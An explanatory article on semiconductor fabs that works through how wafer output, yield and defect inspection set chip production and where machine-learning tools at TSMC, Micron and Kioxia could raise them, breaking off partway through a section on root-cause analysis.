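# Bottlenecks in semiconductor fabrication that AI systems could address

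## How a chip factory works and what sets its output

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes chips by building up layers of patterned material on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon, usually 300 mm across. Each wafer carries many copies of one chip, called dies, which a saw later cuts apart. Some fabs belong to companies that design their own chips, such as Intel and Samsung. Others belong to foundries, which make chips under contract for other companies. The largest foundry is TSMC of Taiwan.

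Running a fab takes a lot of engineering work besides production. People and software look for defects, work out why chips fail, keep machines adjusted, choose machine settings, compute the patterns to print and decide which wafer goes where next. Any of these jobs can become a bottleneck, and AI systems already do part of each. How much a better system would add depends on how the job affects the factory's output, which is easiest to see by following a wafer.

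### One wafer's route

The loop begins with deposition, in which a machine lays a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, which is sensitive to light. In lithography, light passes a pattern from a plate called a mask to the resist, through optics that shrink it. With the more common of the two types of resist, the areas the light hits become soluble and a developer washes them off, uncovering the film beneath in the shape of the pattern. Etching removes the uncovered film with gases or chemical baths. Some layers also need ion implantation, which bombards the silicon with charged atoms to change how well it conducts. Then the leftover resist comes off, cleaning tools wash the surface, measuring tools check the result, and the wafer goes back for its next layer. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*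 (Li, 2023), written for ASML, the Dutch company that makes lithography machines, describes most of this sequence.

A wafer of advanced logic chips may go through the lithography cycle 80 times or more, according to IEEE's *Semiconductor device manufacture*. The number has risen over the generations. ECIA, a trade body for electronic components, counts 40 to 50 mask layers for a 28 nm chip, 80 to 85 at 7 nm and perhaps 100 at 5 nm. These nanometre figures are names for chip generations. Malay Mail's *Tiny tech, big AI power* (2026) explains that "2 nm", the label for chips TSMC now mass-produces, is a marketing term and that no component in them is that size. Chipmakers print the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and the coarser ones with older machines that use longer wavelengths. The supply of EUV machines also limits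 output.

Published step counts vary a lot. ASML has given "thousands" in Li's article and "hundreds" in its own *How microchips are made*. Yinug's *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage*, a 2021 text from the US Semiconductor Industry Association, puts the maximum at 1,400. The counts probably differ partly because some include rinses or measurements as steps and others don't. More than a thousand is a fair working figure for the leading edge.

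Real production records are scarce, but *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (Rahman, McCreadie and colleagues, 2026) uses them for 22 lots (batches of wafers that travel together) on a working Seagate line, an older one that handles 200 mm wafers. The median route had 646 steps, but the records covered only 57 kinds of operation on 186 machines. Every lot therefore kept returning to operations it had already been through, a pattern engineers call re-entrant flow.

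Cycle time is the time from a wafer's entry into the fab to its completion, including waiting. Yinug puts it at about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, with up to 6 more weeks for assembly, packaging and testing. For a chip with 100 layers, 14 to 20 weeks is about 1 to 1.4 days per layer. Yinug's figures predate 2 nm production, but there is no sign that newer chips need fewer steps. A wafer spends most of its time in the fab waiting (EmbeddedRelated).

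### Settings, measurements and corrections

Engineers call a production machine a tool. Many tools have several chambers, which are sealed compartments for processing wafers, and robots that move wafers between them. A recipe is the group of settings a tool uses for one process step, such as pressure, power, gas flow, temperature and time. Two chambers of the same model running the same recipe can still give slightly different results, so engineers have to keep working to match them.

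Metrology measures dimensions, thickness or alignment on a wafer, while inspection looks for defects, which can be very small. A single speck can ruin a chip, so the cleanrooms ASML describes allow no more than 10 particles of 100 to 200 nm in a cubic metre of air, and none larger. Measuring every wafer after every step would take too long, so fabs measure a sample. Virtual metrology predicts some of the missing measurements from the processing tool's sensor data.

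A fab can use measurements to correct its processes. Run-to-run control adjusts a recipe between wafers or lots to cancel the deviation seen on earlier ones. An excursion occurs when a process leaves its normal range and damages wafers until somebody notices. Engineers improve a process through learning cycles, in which they change something, run wafers, measure the result and decide on the next change. If the result shows only on finished wafers, one learning cycle takes at least one full cycle time, which can be about three months.

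Most AI in fabs is machine learning, software that fits a model to past data. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as microscope images into "scratch" and "particle". Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, usually in a simulator, with a numerical reward for good outcomes. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) applies it to running a fab. Bayesian optimisation uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next experiment, which helps when every experiment uses up wafers.

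LLM agents are newer. They are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that plan steps, call software or instruments, and act on the results. A hypothetical AI system, far more capable than any in use, would do all of a fab's digital engineering work at expert quality and ten times human speed.

### Good dies per month

Yield is the fraction of dies on finished wafers that work. It falls as defect density rises, meaning the number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre of wafer (written D0), and for a given defect density it is lower for large chips than for small ones. Monthly output then follows from three numbers:

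**good dies per month = finished wafers per month × die sites per wafer × yield**

This is true by definition, so the only argument can be about the inputs.

A hypothetical reference factory illustrates the identity. It finishes 10,000 wafers a month, all carrying one chip design with an area of 8 square centimetres, about the size of a large AI processor. A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 square centimetres, equal to about 88 such chips, but this factory fits only 60 die sites on each wafer because rectangles do not fill a circle and the rim is unusable. With a yield of 0.45, it produces 10,000 × 60 × 0.45 = 270,000 good dies a month, or 27 per wafer.

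These numbers are invented. Chipmakers rarely publish yields, and 0.45 is a convenient choice that leaves plenty of room for improvement. The wafer count is realistic in size. *20.000 Wafer pro Monat* (Niederste-Berg, 2026) put TSMC's 2 nm production at 20,000 wafers a month in July 2026, twice the invented figure.

A factory's monthly output is limited by its bottleneck tool, the type of tool that can process the fewest wafers a month. The flow is re-entrant, meaning each wafer returns to the same type of tool many times. Suppose each wafer needs 20 passes through one type, and the factory's tools of that type can complete 200,000 passes a month in total. The factory can then finish at most 10,000 wafers a month, however fast its other tools run. If better maintenance raised the working time of the bottleneck tools from 80% to 84% of the month, they could complete 210,000 passes and the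 factory could finish 10,500 wafers, provided no other tool type became the new limit. The same improvement on a tool with spare capacity would not increase output.

### Which bottlenecks add chips

The number of die sites on a wafer depends on the size of the chip, which the designer chooses. The fab can therefore increase output only by raising yield or finishing more wafers. Much of the AI work in chipmaking does neither directly, but shortens development instead.

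**Yield.** Finding defects, tracing them to a cause and keeping equipment on target can all raise yield. If the reference factory's yield rose from 0.45 to 0.50, it would make 300,000 good dies a month, 11% more, from the same wafers and machines. The gain is much smaller when yield is already high, and going from 0.90 to 0.95 would add less than 6%. Yield cannot exceed 1, so the reference factory could never get more than 600,000 good dies from its 10,000 wafers.

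**Wafer output.** Scheduling can raise wafer output by keeping the bottleneck tool from standing idle, and fault detection can raise it by preventing breakdowns there. Raising output from 10,000 to 10,500 wafers gives 283,500 good dies at the old yield. When chips are scarce, fabs often have little slack to recover. Yinug reports that they typically run above 80% of capacity in a strong market, and some run at between 90 and 100%.

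Recipe development, mask computation and the simulation of new materials mostly affect when a product reaches production. Yinug estimates that perfecting a process for volume production takes around 24 weeks. If software cut four weeks from that, the reference factory would start full production about a month sooner. If its tools would otherwise have stood idle, this would yield a one-time gain of up to 270,000 good dies. If they would have spent the month on an older chip, the factory would finish no more wafers than before, but it would make the newer product earlier. Companies will pay a lot for an earlier start, but it doesn't permanently raise monthly output.

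Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, divides the time spent on chip design into producing a candidate design, establishing that it is acceptable, and making or observing something physical. Wang argues that producing candidates faster can leave the other two as the limit. The same holds in a fab, where an engineer who has a new recipe in ten minutes still has to wait for the wafers.

Shortening the cycle time speeds up learning cycles and delivery, but it doesn't raise output if the bottleneck tool stays as busy as before. At 16 weeks per wafer, the reference factory has about 37,000 wafers in progress at any moment. Halving the cycle time would cut this to about 18,000, but the factory would still finish 10,000 wafers a month.

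Some jobs affect more than one number in the identity. A better recipe shortens development and may also raise yield for years afterwards. If an excursion ruins 200 wafers, the reference factory loses 5,400 good dies, or 2% of a month's output. This loss counts as fewer finished wafers if the factory scraps them, or as lower yield if it completes them. Sorting jobs by the number they affect is still useful because it gives a quick way to test any claimed speed-up, by asking which number changes and by how much.

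### What TSMC uses, by NVIDIA's account

The broadest public account of this work at a leading foundry is a press release that NVIDIA (2026) issued on 1 June. NVIDIA sells the processors and software in question and is also a TSMC customer, so neither company is a neutral source. The processors are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel and are usually compared with ordinary central processors (CPUs).

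| Work | NVIDIA product | Status at TSMC | Figure from NVIDIA | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask computation | cuLitho | is using | 20–50% better "cost effectiveness or cycle time" than on CPUs | development time |
| Chemistry simulation for new materials | cuEST | is using | 50 times faster on average | development time |
| Process control | cuML | is using | none | yield |
| Scheduling | CUDA programs on H200 GPUs | is using | none | wafer output |
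| Defect classification | Metropolis, TAO Toolkit | is using | none | yield |
| Trying out tool layouts in a virtual fab, "FabTwin" | Omniverse | is exploring | none | planning, before any building |

The last column applies the sorting above and is not NVIDIA's. Both figures in the announcement are for computing jobs that shorten development. For the three uses that could add good dies every month, NVIDIA claims "significant reduction in process variation", "notable improvements in fab productivity" and better detection of nanometre-scale defects, but gives no numbers. The missing numbers don't show that the gains are small, because TSMC has good commercial reasons to keep yield and productivity data private. But without them, outsiders cannot work out from the announcement how many extra chips these uses would yield.

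In the line giving the 20–50% figure, "cycle time" must mean the time taken to compute the mask, not the weeks a wafer spends in the fab, because the comparison is with the same computation on CPUs. The "or" also doesn't specify whether TSMC got cheaper masks, faster masks or some mix of the two.

Defect classification and process control use machine learning, but some other entries on the list are not AI in the usual sense. NVIDIA describes cuLitho, for lithography, and cuEST, for simulating electronic structure, as GPU-accelerated libraries, and the scheduling entry is about GPU-accelerated computation. Such programs can run much faster on a GPU without learning anything from data.

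According to NVIDIA, TSMC distils hundreds of thousands of process parameters from thousands of steps into inputs for its process-control models. This matters because most of those parameters are little use for predicting any given outcome. *Fabs Begin Ramping Up Machine Learning*, an older article in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, reports that most experts agreed that often only around ten inputs matter. One of them warned that a model with too many inputs would start to correlate process results with the day of the week.

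TSMC's own publications support part of the map. Its *Engineering Performance Optimization* describes AI systems that detect and classify faults and control equipment and processes, and its 2024 annual report lists the same uses. So NVIDIA is not the only source for TSMC's use of AI in process control, but neither TSMC publication reports a measured gain from it.

FabTwin is at a much earlier stage. It is meant to compare tool layouts in a virtual factory and find constraints before anyone commits money to a physical one. TSMC is still only exploring the software, so NVIDIA's claim that the approach "vastly improves planning efficiency" is a forecast until TSMC reports having planned a fab with it.

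## Finding and classifying defects on wafers

Defect inspection adds to a fab's output mostly by revealing a bad machine before it damages more wafers. Once a line in the circuit is broken, finding the break rarely saves the die. Lithography is the main exception, because the fab can strip faulty resist before etching and print the layer again. If better inspection had halved the time it took to notice the 200-wafer excursion in the reference factory, and the damage had built up at a steady rate, the factory would have kept 2,700 more good dies, or 1% of a month's output.

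### From optical scan to lot decision

Inspection usually starts with an optical tool that scans the wafer and records an image of its surface. All the dies should look the same, so software subtracts the image of one die from that of its neighbour. Wherever the difference exceeds a threshold, the tool logs a candidate defect and its coordinates.

Most candidates are harmless ones that engineers call nuisance events. Typical causes are a slightly thicker patch of film, a rough line edge or a speck where there is no circuitry. Raising the detection threshold removes many nuisance events but also removes faint real defects.

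A rough calculation shows how sharp this trade-off is. Suppose each pixel covers a 50 nm square, so that a 300 mm wafer has about 28 trillion pixels, and the noise follows a normal distribution. With the threshold at seven standard deviations, noise alone produces about 36 false candidates per wafer. At six it produces 28,000, and at five about 8 million. A real defect with a signal of five standard deviations is in the recorded image, but brightness alone can't distinguish it from noise. Real noise departs from this model because much of it comes from the process and repeats from die to die, so the counts are only illustrative.

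A second program then tries to discard the nuisance events. The remaining candidates go to review in a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which sweeps a focused beam of electrons over a small area and forms a much sharper image than light can. This is slow, so fabs review only a sample. Applied Materials' *Separating the Signal from the Noise* puts today's typical sample at several hundred candidates. Applied Materials sells these microscopes, so it benefits if fabs want larger samples, but its argument is sound. If nearly all the candidates are nuisance events, a few hundred images contain too few real defects to show which type is most common.

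Next, a person or a program classifies each defect in the review images by type, such as particle, scratch, void (a hole in the material) or bridge (an unwanted connection between two lines). An engineer's judgment, or a rule the engineers have written, then determines whether the lot is held for investigation or released to the next step.

Whether to hold a lot depends on costs as well as on the images. Suppose that releasing a faulty lot loses 200 good dies, including dies on later wafers processed by the same machine, and that holding a lot costs the equivalent of 5 dies in delay and engineers' time. Holding is worthwhile when the chance of a real fault is above 5/200, or 2.5%. With costs like these, a well-run fab will hold many lots that turn out to be fine.

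### Rare defects and false alarms

Because real defects are rare, filtering out nuisance events is harder than a filter's accuracy suggests. Suppose the optical tool flags 10,000 events on a wafer and 100 of them are real defects. A filter with a recall of 95% keeps 95 of the real defects. If its specificity is also 95%, it discards 95% of the 9,900 harmless events but still keeps 495 of them.

A classifier that keeps 95 real defects and 5% of 9,900 harmless events passes on 590 events, of which 495 are false alarms. Its precision is therefore 16%.

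Raising the filter's recall to 99% would find 99 real defects but barely improve precision, to 17%. Specificity matters far more, as the next table shows for a filter with recall fixed at 95%.

| Specificity | Real defects kept | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 99% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 99.9% | 95 | about 10 | 91% |

A precision of 16% is a big improvement for choosing which events to review with the SEM, though it would be very poor if every alarm stopped a lot. Reviewing 300 of the original 10,000 events at random will turn up about 3 real defects, compared with about 48 from reviewing 300 of the 590 events that the filter kept.

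The five real defects that the filter discarded are a bigger worry. Engineers measure recall on known defect types. If a new type looks unlike anything in the training images, the filter could discard nearly all examples of it while still achieving 95% recall on the known ones. A fab can guard against this by also sending a small random sample of the rejected events to the microscope, which takes some extra review time.

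Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is misleading here. A program that rejects every event finds no defects, yet its accuracy is 99%, higher than the 95% of the filter above.

### What the models do

Older inspection software uses rules that set a nominal value and a tolerance from the statistics of past data and flag anything outside that tolerance, according to Charlie Zhu of the equipment maker Nordson Test & Inspection in Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Models Transform Defect Inspection And Review, But Can Fail To Scale* (June 2026). Adding a parameter by hand is tedious and often takes an expert. A trained model can learn the new distinction from labelled examples if they vary enough.

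The most common model is the convolutional neural network, which slides small numerical filters over an image. Each filter responds to a local pattern such as an edge or a spot. Later layers combine these responses into larger shapes, and the last layer gives a score for each defect type. Training sets the filters, so engineers don't have to specify in advance what a scratch looks like. The same design can serve as a nuisance filter on optical images or as a classifier on SEM images. *Scanning Electron Microscopy-based Automatic Defect Inspection for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Dehaerne, 2024) systematically reviews the research on SEM images.

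Neural networks also help at the wafer's edge, where the subtraction method fails because the dies are incomplete and have no proper neighbour to compare with. Woo Young Han of Onto Innovation, another equipment maker, told Semiconductor Engineering that deep learning handles these partial dies better. The edge now matters more because some new products consist of whole wafers bonded face to face. In the same article, Errol Akomer of Microtronic says an AI inspection system now catches specks of tungsten left at the rim after polishing that traditional techniques could not detect.

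MoveTheNeedle.news' *Kioxia's AI breakthrough puts chip flaws in sharp focus* (2026) describes how a vision transformer cuts a picture into small patches, turns each into numbers and uses a mechanism called attention to weigh how the patches relate to each other. Several "attention heads" do this in parallel, and in principle each can pick up a different feature. But researchers at Kioxia, a Japanese memory maker, found that the attention of DINOv2, a widely used model, was heavily biased towards the middle of the image. They developed a training method that makes the heads divide their focus.

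Kioxia's reason is practical. An engineer with a borderline case needs to know which part of the image led to the label, because the label alone doesn't help. The bias towards the middle of the image may do little harm in SEM review, since the microscope aims at the candidate defect's coordinates and the defect should be near the centre anyway. It could matter more on an image of a whole wafer, where many patterns lie at the rim.

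Training images of defects are scarce because good processes make few defects. Zhu says many of the data sets Nordson gets from customers therefore have far more good examples than bad ones, and the bad ones are spread over many defect types. Few-shot methods try to classify defects from a handful of examples per type. One common approach uses a network already trained on other images to turn each picture into a list of numbers, averages the lists for each defect type, and assigns a new picture to the type with the nearest average. This works if the earlier training made the network respond to the features that distinguish the types. Otherwise, two defects that have different consequences for the fab can end up with almost the same numbers.

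Engineers can also add synthetic defect images, produced by a simulator or a generative model, to the real ones. According to Akomer, this is often essential for training a stable model. An abstract for a talk at SEMICON Taiwan, a trade show, also credits synthetic defects alone with raising model accuracy, but gives no figure.

Han suggests using synthetic images to validate inspection systems as well as to train them, before a new process has produced enough real defects. This is risky because a simulator includes only the defect mechanisms its developers thought of, so a model could score well on simulated defects and still miss real ones. Zhu considers real data best and would use simulation only when there is none.

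### Whole-wafer maps and public benchmarks

After a wafer is finished, the fab tests each die electrically and marks it on a map as working or failed. The failures often form a pattern. A line of failed dies suggests a scratch, and a ring at the rim suggests that a process was uneven there. A classifier can treat the map as a small image, with each die as one pixel, and label the pattern, which gives engineers a first clue to the cause.

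WM-811K, the best-known public benchmark for this task, contains 811,457 wafer maps from real production, but experts labelled only 172,950 of them. Of these, 147,431 have no pattern and 25,519 show one of eight patterns, from 9,680 edge rings down to 149 "near-full" wafers on which almost every die failed. Labelling every map "no pattern" would be right 85% of the time. A model could reach 95% accuracy while failing on most of the rare patterns, so recall for each pattern is much more informative than overall accuracy.

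The benchmark also omits much of what makes classification hard in a fab. Its maps show only whether each die passed or failed, without microscope images or a record of which layer went wrong and which machines the wafer visited. Each labelled map has a single pattern, but a production wafer can have a scratch and an edge ring at once. The set of eight patterns is fixed, while a fab keeps introducing products and processes that fail in new ways. If a researcher splits the maps at random, wafers from the same lot can end up in both the training and test sets, whereas a model in production has to classify wafers made later than the ones it trained on.

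In a technical post for developers, NVIDIA gives two of these difficulties as reasons why fabs still fall back on manual inspection. Conventional classifiers need frequent retraining as processes, tools and products change, and they confuse patterns that look alike but mean different things, such as failures in the centre of the wafer and a local cluster elsewhere. NVIDIA proposes vision-language models, which take both images and text, and vision foundation models, large networks trained on huge numbers of unlabelled images. A vision foundation model should need fewer labels for each new pattern, though somebody would still have to notice that the pattern is new.

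Vendors' accuracy figures need the same scrutiny as benchmark scores. Semiconductor Engineering's *Enabling Production-Ready AI For Semiconductor Manufacturing* describes software from Averroes AI that reportedly reaches accuracy in the upper 90s from as few as 30 labelled images. Whether that is impressive depends on how common each defect type was in the test, how well a simpler method did on the same images, and how many images were tested. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 30 test images could still have a true error rate of around 10%.

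Nordson trained one general model on X-ray images of solder bumps from many customers to find voids inside the bumps. In 2026, Zhu reported that it processes an image in milliseconds with 90% accuracy. New customers don't have to collect much data before using it. The older method used a fixed contrast between solder and void, which operators had to keep adjusting because the number of X-rays reaching the detector varied. But Zhu doesn't give the share of bumps that had voids or the accuracy of the older method. If fewer than one bump in ten had a void, answering "no void" every time would have been right more often than the model. The speed and the reduced need for data are therefore better supported than any gain in accuracy.

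### Micron, Kioxia and TSMC

Micron, the American memory maker, has published more about its defect classification than most chip companies. An older Micron account describes fabs taking 30 to 40 photographs of each wafer during production. Engineers used to check these by eye and sometimes missed flaws when tired or distracted. Software now searches the images for dots near the edge, continuous or slightly broken lines, and light or dark patches. It flags some defects within seconds and finds others in another scan minutes later. A separate deep-learning system sorts millions of defects a year by type, which technicians used to do by hand.

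Micron reports a 22% reduction in scrap and 50% faster resolution of quality problems between 2016 and 2020. These internal figures cover all of its work with data and AI, including microphones and heat cameras on its machines, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from inspection. Micron also does not give its starting scrap rate, which is needed to calculate the gain in finished wafers. If a fab had been scrapping 2% of its wafers, a 22% cut would lower that to 1.56% and raise the number of finished wafers by about 0.4%.

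More recent evidence is thinner. At Semicon 2026, Shisheer Kotha, Micron's director of smart manufacturing and AI in India, described a system running across the company's sites that detects both known and new defect patterns. Business Standard quotes him as seeing "a huge difference" between the results from the existing classification machines and those from the AI, but gives no numbers. Kotha also says that Micron's models use about 20% public data and 80% company data. If other chipmakers use a similar mix, public benchmark scores are a poor guide to who has the best system in production.

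Better sources don't support a much larger figure circulating online, about 100 million inspection images a month at Micron's site in Gujarat, India. Micron (2026) gave no image count when it opened the site, and Business Standard doesn't give one either. The site turns finished wafers from Micron's factories elsewhere into packaged memory products, so it is not a wafer fab.

Micron's published counts are about a tenth as large. Its older account gives 2.3 million wafer images a week, or about 120 million a year and 10 million a month. *Data science* (2019), from JTC, Singapore's government agency for developing industrial land, also gives 120 million images a year for a Micron production facility, so both figures may well come from the same count. Someone may have reported a yearly figure as a monthly one.

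The larger number, 100 million images a month, isn't absurd for an assembly site. Micron expects Gujarat to assemble and test hundreds of millions of chips in 2027. At 300 million chips a year, that would be four images per chip. Most of the images would presumably show cut dies and packages, so they wouldn't be evidence of how well AI finds defects in a wafer fab.

Kioxia also uses deep learning to classify defects at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant's inspection tools capture hundreds of thousands of images a day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news, which is at least 6 million a month. TSMC also classifies defects automatically, according to NVIDIA. Three large chipmakers therefore use automatic classification in production, but none has published the precision or recall that would show how well it works there.

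### Why pilots stall

PDF Solutions, which sells data-analysis software to chipmakers, estimates in Semiconductor Engineering's June article that over 70% of AI projects stall after the pilot stage. The figure deserves some caution because it covers AI projects in general and PDF Solutions sells a remedy. The company attributes the stalls to scattered data, old factory software, too little time from experts, and no clear plan for who runs the system once it works. These reasons are specific enough to check against the inspection sequence.

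To be useful across a factory, a defect classifier needs every image to be linked to the right wafer, die position, layer, machine and time. During a pilot, an engineer can repair these records by hand. Marc Jacobs of PDF Solutions says that a human analyst notices when data doesn't fit together and works around it, whereas an automated step never receives the missing context. Merged companies are especially prone to mismatched records because their sites name lots and label fields differently. If two sites use different wafer identifiers, a classifier can classify every image correctly and still fail to connect a defect seen in the fab with a failure seen months later at the packaging plant.

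Fabs also have to evaluate terabytes of inspection images an hour, according to a workshop report from SEMI, the industry's trade association. A model that takes ten seconds per image may work in a pilot but be too slow for production.

Most of this is ordinary software work, including the tedious matching of records, and a far more capable AI system could plausibly do it well. It would still need access to the data, which companies may refuse to give for commercial reasons.

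### The limit set by light and electrons

Better software doesn't remove the physical limit on inspection, which comes from how much signal a microscope can collect in a given time.

The first limit on optical tools is the wavelength of light. With a wavelength of 200 nm and lenses that collect light over a wide angle, the smallest spacing an optical image can resolve is around 110 nm. A smaller defect shows up, if at all, as a slight change in brightness. For particles much smaller than the wavelength, the scattered light falls with the sixth power of the diameter, so the tool needs 64 times as much light or 64 times as long to collect the same number of photons from a particle half as wide. Stronger light can damage the wafer, but shorter wavelengths help.

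Scanning electron microscopes (SEMs) resolve much finer detail than optical tools but take far longer. Suppose an SEM uses pixels 10 nm on a side and reads 100 million of them a second. A 300 mm wafer has about 7 × 10¹⁴ such pixels, so scanning a single layer would take about 82 days, more than half of an advanced wafer's cycle time.

The microscope can't simply hurry, because electrons arrive at random. If a pixel collects N electrons on average, the count varies by about √N. A defect that changes the signal by a fraction c therefore stands out from the noise by

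**cN / √N = c√N**

For a defect that changes the signal by 10% to stand out by five standard deviations, each pixel needs N = 2,500 electrons, because √N has to be 50. A beam that spends a quarter as long on each pixel yields 625 electrons, and the same defect stands out by only 2.5 standard deviations.

Finer pixels lengthen the scan in two ways. Halving the pixel's width means four times as many pixels in the same area. A beam focused to half the width also carries only about a quarter of the current, if the electron source and the angle of the beam stay the same, so each pixel takes four times as long. The whole scan therefore takes sixteen times as long, or about three and a half years instead of 82 days. Hardware can shorten this by using many parallel beams, which divides the time by the number of beams, but even 100 beams would need about 20 hours for the coarser scan.

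In practice, fabs scan tiny areas. The single beam covers 0.36 square centimetres in an hour, less than a twentieth of one die in the reference factory. If defects fall at random, that factory's yield of 0.45 for a die of 8 square centimetres implies about 0.1 chip-killing defects per square centimetre across all layers. An hour of scanning at random would find one less than one time in 25. Electron beams are therefore much better at checking candidate defects the optical tool has found, or at finding faults that recur at the same place in every die, than at searching for stray particles.

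Software can make better use of the existing signal. Subtracting a neighbouring die from the one under inspection adds the neighbour's noise to the result. Subtracting the average of 20 dies instead removes most of that extra noise, so a defect that stood out by 5 standard deviations stands out by 6.9. In the earlier optical example, this cuts the number of equally strong false candidates from about 8 million to about 70. The noise of the inspected die remains, so averaging any number of dies cannot improve the signal-to-noise ratio by more than a factor of 1.41 over subtracting a single neighbour. Neural networks can go further by using the shape of a defect, the design of the circuit or images in several wavelengths, which a simple brightness threshold ignores.

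AI can also choose where to point the beam. In a method described by Yu, Zanon and Bamb of PDF Solutions, software learns how the beam behaves on a product's layout and directs it to the places most likely to have detectable defects. It favours metal lines that give a clear signal, are long enough to be worth checking and have suitable electrical grounding. Grounding matters because a broken line charges up under the beam and changes brightness, so looking at one end can reveal a break further along. Scanning 10 pixels at the end of a 1,000-pixel line takes a hundredth of the time needed to scan the whole line. Yu, Zanon and Bamb say this checks a much larger share of the observable wiring in the same time. It doesn't help with lines whose brightness stays the same when they break.

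Analysis can't recover detail that the microscope didn't record. A network trained to sharpen blurred images fills in the missing detail based on its training images, in which most lines are intact, so it may draw a broken line as a whole one. Analysis also can't find defects in places the beam never scanned, or buried defects that change neither the light nor the electrons coming back. Many of these defects are discovered only when the finished dies fail their electrical tests, and by then the machine responsible may have processed thousands more wafers.

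## Tracing lost yield to its causes

When finished dies fail their electrical tests, engineers have to trace the failures back to the step, machine or design feature that caused them. How they search depends on whether the loss is random or systematic.

Random loss comes from defects that can land anywhere, such as stray particles. Systematic loss has a repeating cause, so the failures appear in the same part of the wafer, on wafers from the same machine, or at the same feature of the circuit. For example, a badly adjusted etching chamber can ruin a ring of dies on every wafer, and fixing the chamber recovers the whole ring at once. Random defects usually have many small sources, and engineers reduce them gradually.

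### Two yield models

If killing defects land independently and are equally likely everywhere, the number on a die follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare, independent events. A die works only if it has none, which gives

**Y = exp(−A·D0)**

Y is the yield, A is the area of the die in square centimetres, D0 is the defect density per square centimetre, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. A·D0 is the average number of killing defects per die.

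At a D0 of 0.10, the reference chip of 8 square centimetres has 0.8 killing defects on average, which gives its yield of 0.45. Halving D0 to 0.05 raises the yield to 0.67 and the reference factory's output from 270,000 to about 402,000 good dies a month. For a chip of 1 square centimetre, the same improvement raises yield only from 0.90 to 0.95.

A yield percentage therefore means very little without the size of the chip. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Trial Yield Reportedly Exceeds 60%* (2024) quotes Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, making this complaint about reports of TSMC's trial yields.

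Real defects tend to cluster, for example when a chamber sheds a burst of particles. For the same D0, clustering raises yield, because ten defects on one die ruin one die and ten defects on separate dies ruin ten. The negative binomial model allows for this:

**Y = (1 + A·D0/α)^(−α)**

A small value of the new symbol, α, means that defects cluster strongly, and as α grows the formula approaches the Poisson one. The model lets the expected number of defects vary from die to die around A·D0, following a gamma distribution (a flexible family of curves for positive quantities), and averages the Poisson yield over that variation.

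| Chip | Model | Yield at D0 = 0.10 | Yield at D0 = 0.05 | Extra good dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | Poisson | 0.90 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 8 cm² | Poisson | 0.45 | 0.67 | 49% |
| 8 cm² | negative binomial, α = 2 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 36% |

In practice, engineers know the yield and have to infer D0. If the reference chip's yield of 0.45 came from clustered defects with α = 2, D0 would be about 0.12, and halving it would raise yield to 0.64. That is slightly lower than the yield the Poisson model predicts, but the choice of model matters less than chip size.

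Neither formula includes systematic loss, so engineers often multiply the result by a second factor for the share of dies unaffected by it. If a bad ring ruins 10% of the dies on every wafer, the factor is 0.90 and the measured yield falls from 0.449 to 0.404.

Engineers can recover the 0.90 by treating each pair of neighbouring dies as one chip of 16 square centimetres. If all failures were independent, both dies would work in 0.404² = 0.163 of pairs. The measured figure is 0.182, because whole pairs lie inside or outside the ring. Dividing 0.163 by 0.182 gives about 0.90. Clustered random defects produce a similar excess of good pairs, so engineers also need to check the wafer maps.

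### Chips with faulty blocks switched off

Large processors contain many copies of the same block, and a company can switch off a faulty block and still sell the chip, which greatly changes the yield calculation.

Suppose 12 identical blocks of half a square centimetre take up 6 of the reference chip's 8 square centimetres, and the other 2 hold circuitry that every chip needs. At a D0 of 0.10, each block has a 95.1% chance of working and the shared circuitry has an 81.9% chance. If the company sells every chip with working shared circuitry and at least 10 working blocks, it can sell 80% of its chips, although only 45% work fully.

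Halving D0 now raises the sellable share from 0.80 to 0.90, which gives 12% more chips instead of 49% more. Nearly all of the remaining loss is in the shared circuitry, which has no spare. Fully working chips also rise from 56% to 74% of those the company sells. Estimating how many extra AI processors a cleaner process would bring therefore requires knowing whether the fab's quoted yield counts all sellable chips or only fully working ones, and fabs seldom specify.

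### From failed dies to a suspect

Root-cause analysis usually starts with electrical testing. Probes touch the contacts of each die, a tester runs a series of measurements, and software puts each failing die into a numbered bin according to the test it failed. Fabs also measure basic quantities, such as wire resistance, on small test structures beside the dies.

*Discovering Interesting Plots in Production Yield Data Analytics* (2018) describes how analysts plot measurements such as wire resistance against the yield for a chosen bin and look for a trend. If dies fail a certain test mainly on wafers with high wire resistance, analysts mainly suspect the steps that make the wire.

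Next, engineers group wafers with similar failure maps, often using the classifiers described earlier. Analyzing wafers with different faults together weakens the evidence for the cause of each. If half the low-yield wafers have a scratch and the other half a ring, the machine that caused the scratches will have no link to the wafers with rings.

Commonality analysis then compares the machines that good and bad lots passed through. Suppose 20 of the last 100 lots had low yield, and one step runs on four etching tools that each handled 25 lots. If the tools weren't the cause, each would have processed about 5 of the low-yield lots. The odds against a given tool processing 15 or more by chance are about nine million to one, so if one did, engineers would probably stop it the same day.

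In physical failure analysis, engineers locate the fault on a failed die, for instance by the heat or light it gives off, then cut through the spot with an ion beam and examine the cross-section in an electron microscope. Residue at the bottom of a hole would point to the etching step or the cleaning step after it. The analysis destroys the die and takes a lot of skilled work, so engineers can do it for only a few dies. Finally, they run an experiment to confirm the suspected cause.

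### Why there are so many false suspects

Most faults produce a weaker pattern than 15 lots out of 20. A tool that malfunctions only occasionally might have processed 9 of the 20 low-yield lots. The probability of 9 or more by chance is about 2.5%, which would be decent evidence if the engineers had suspected that tool from the start.

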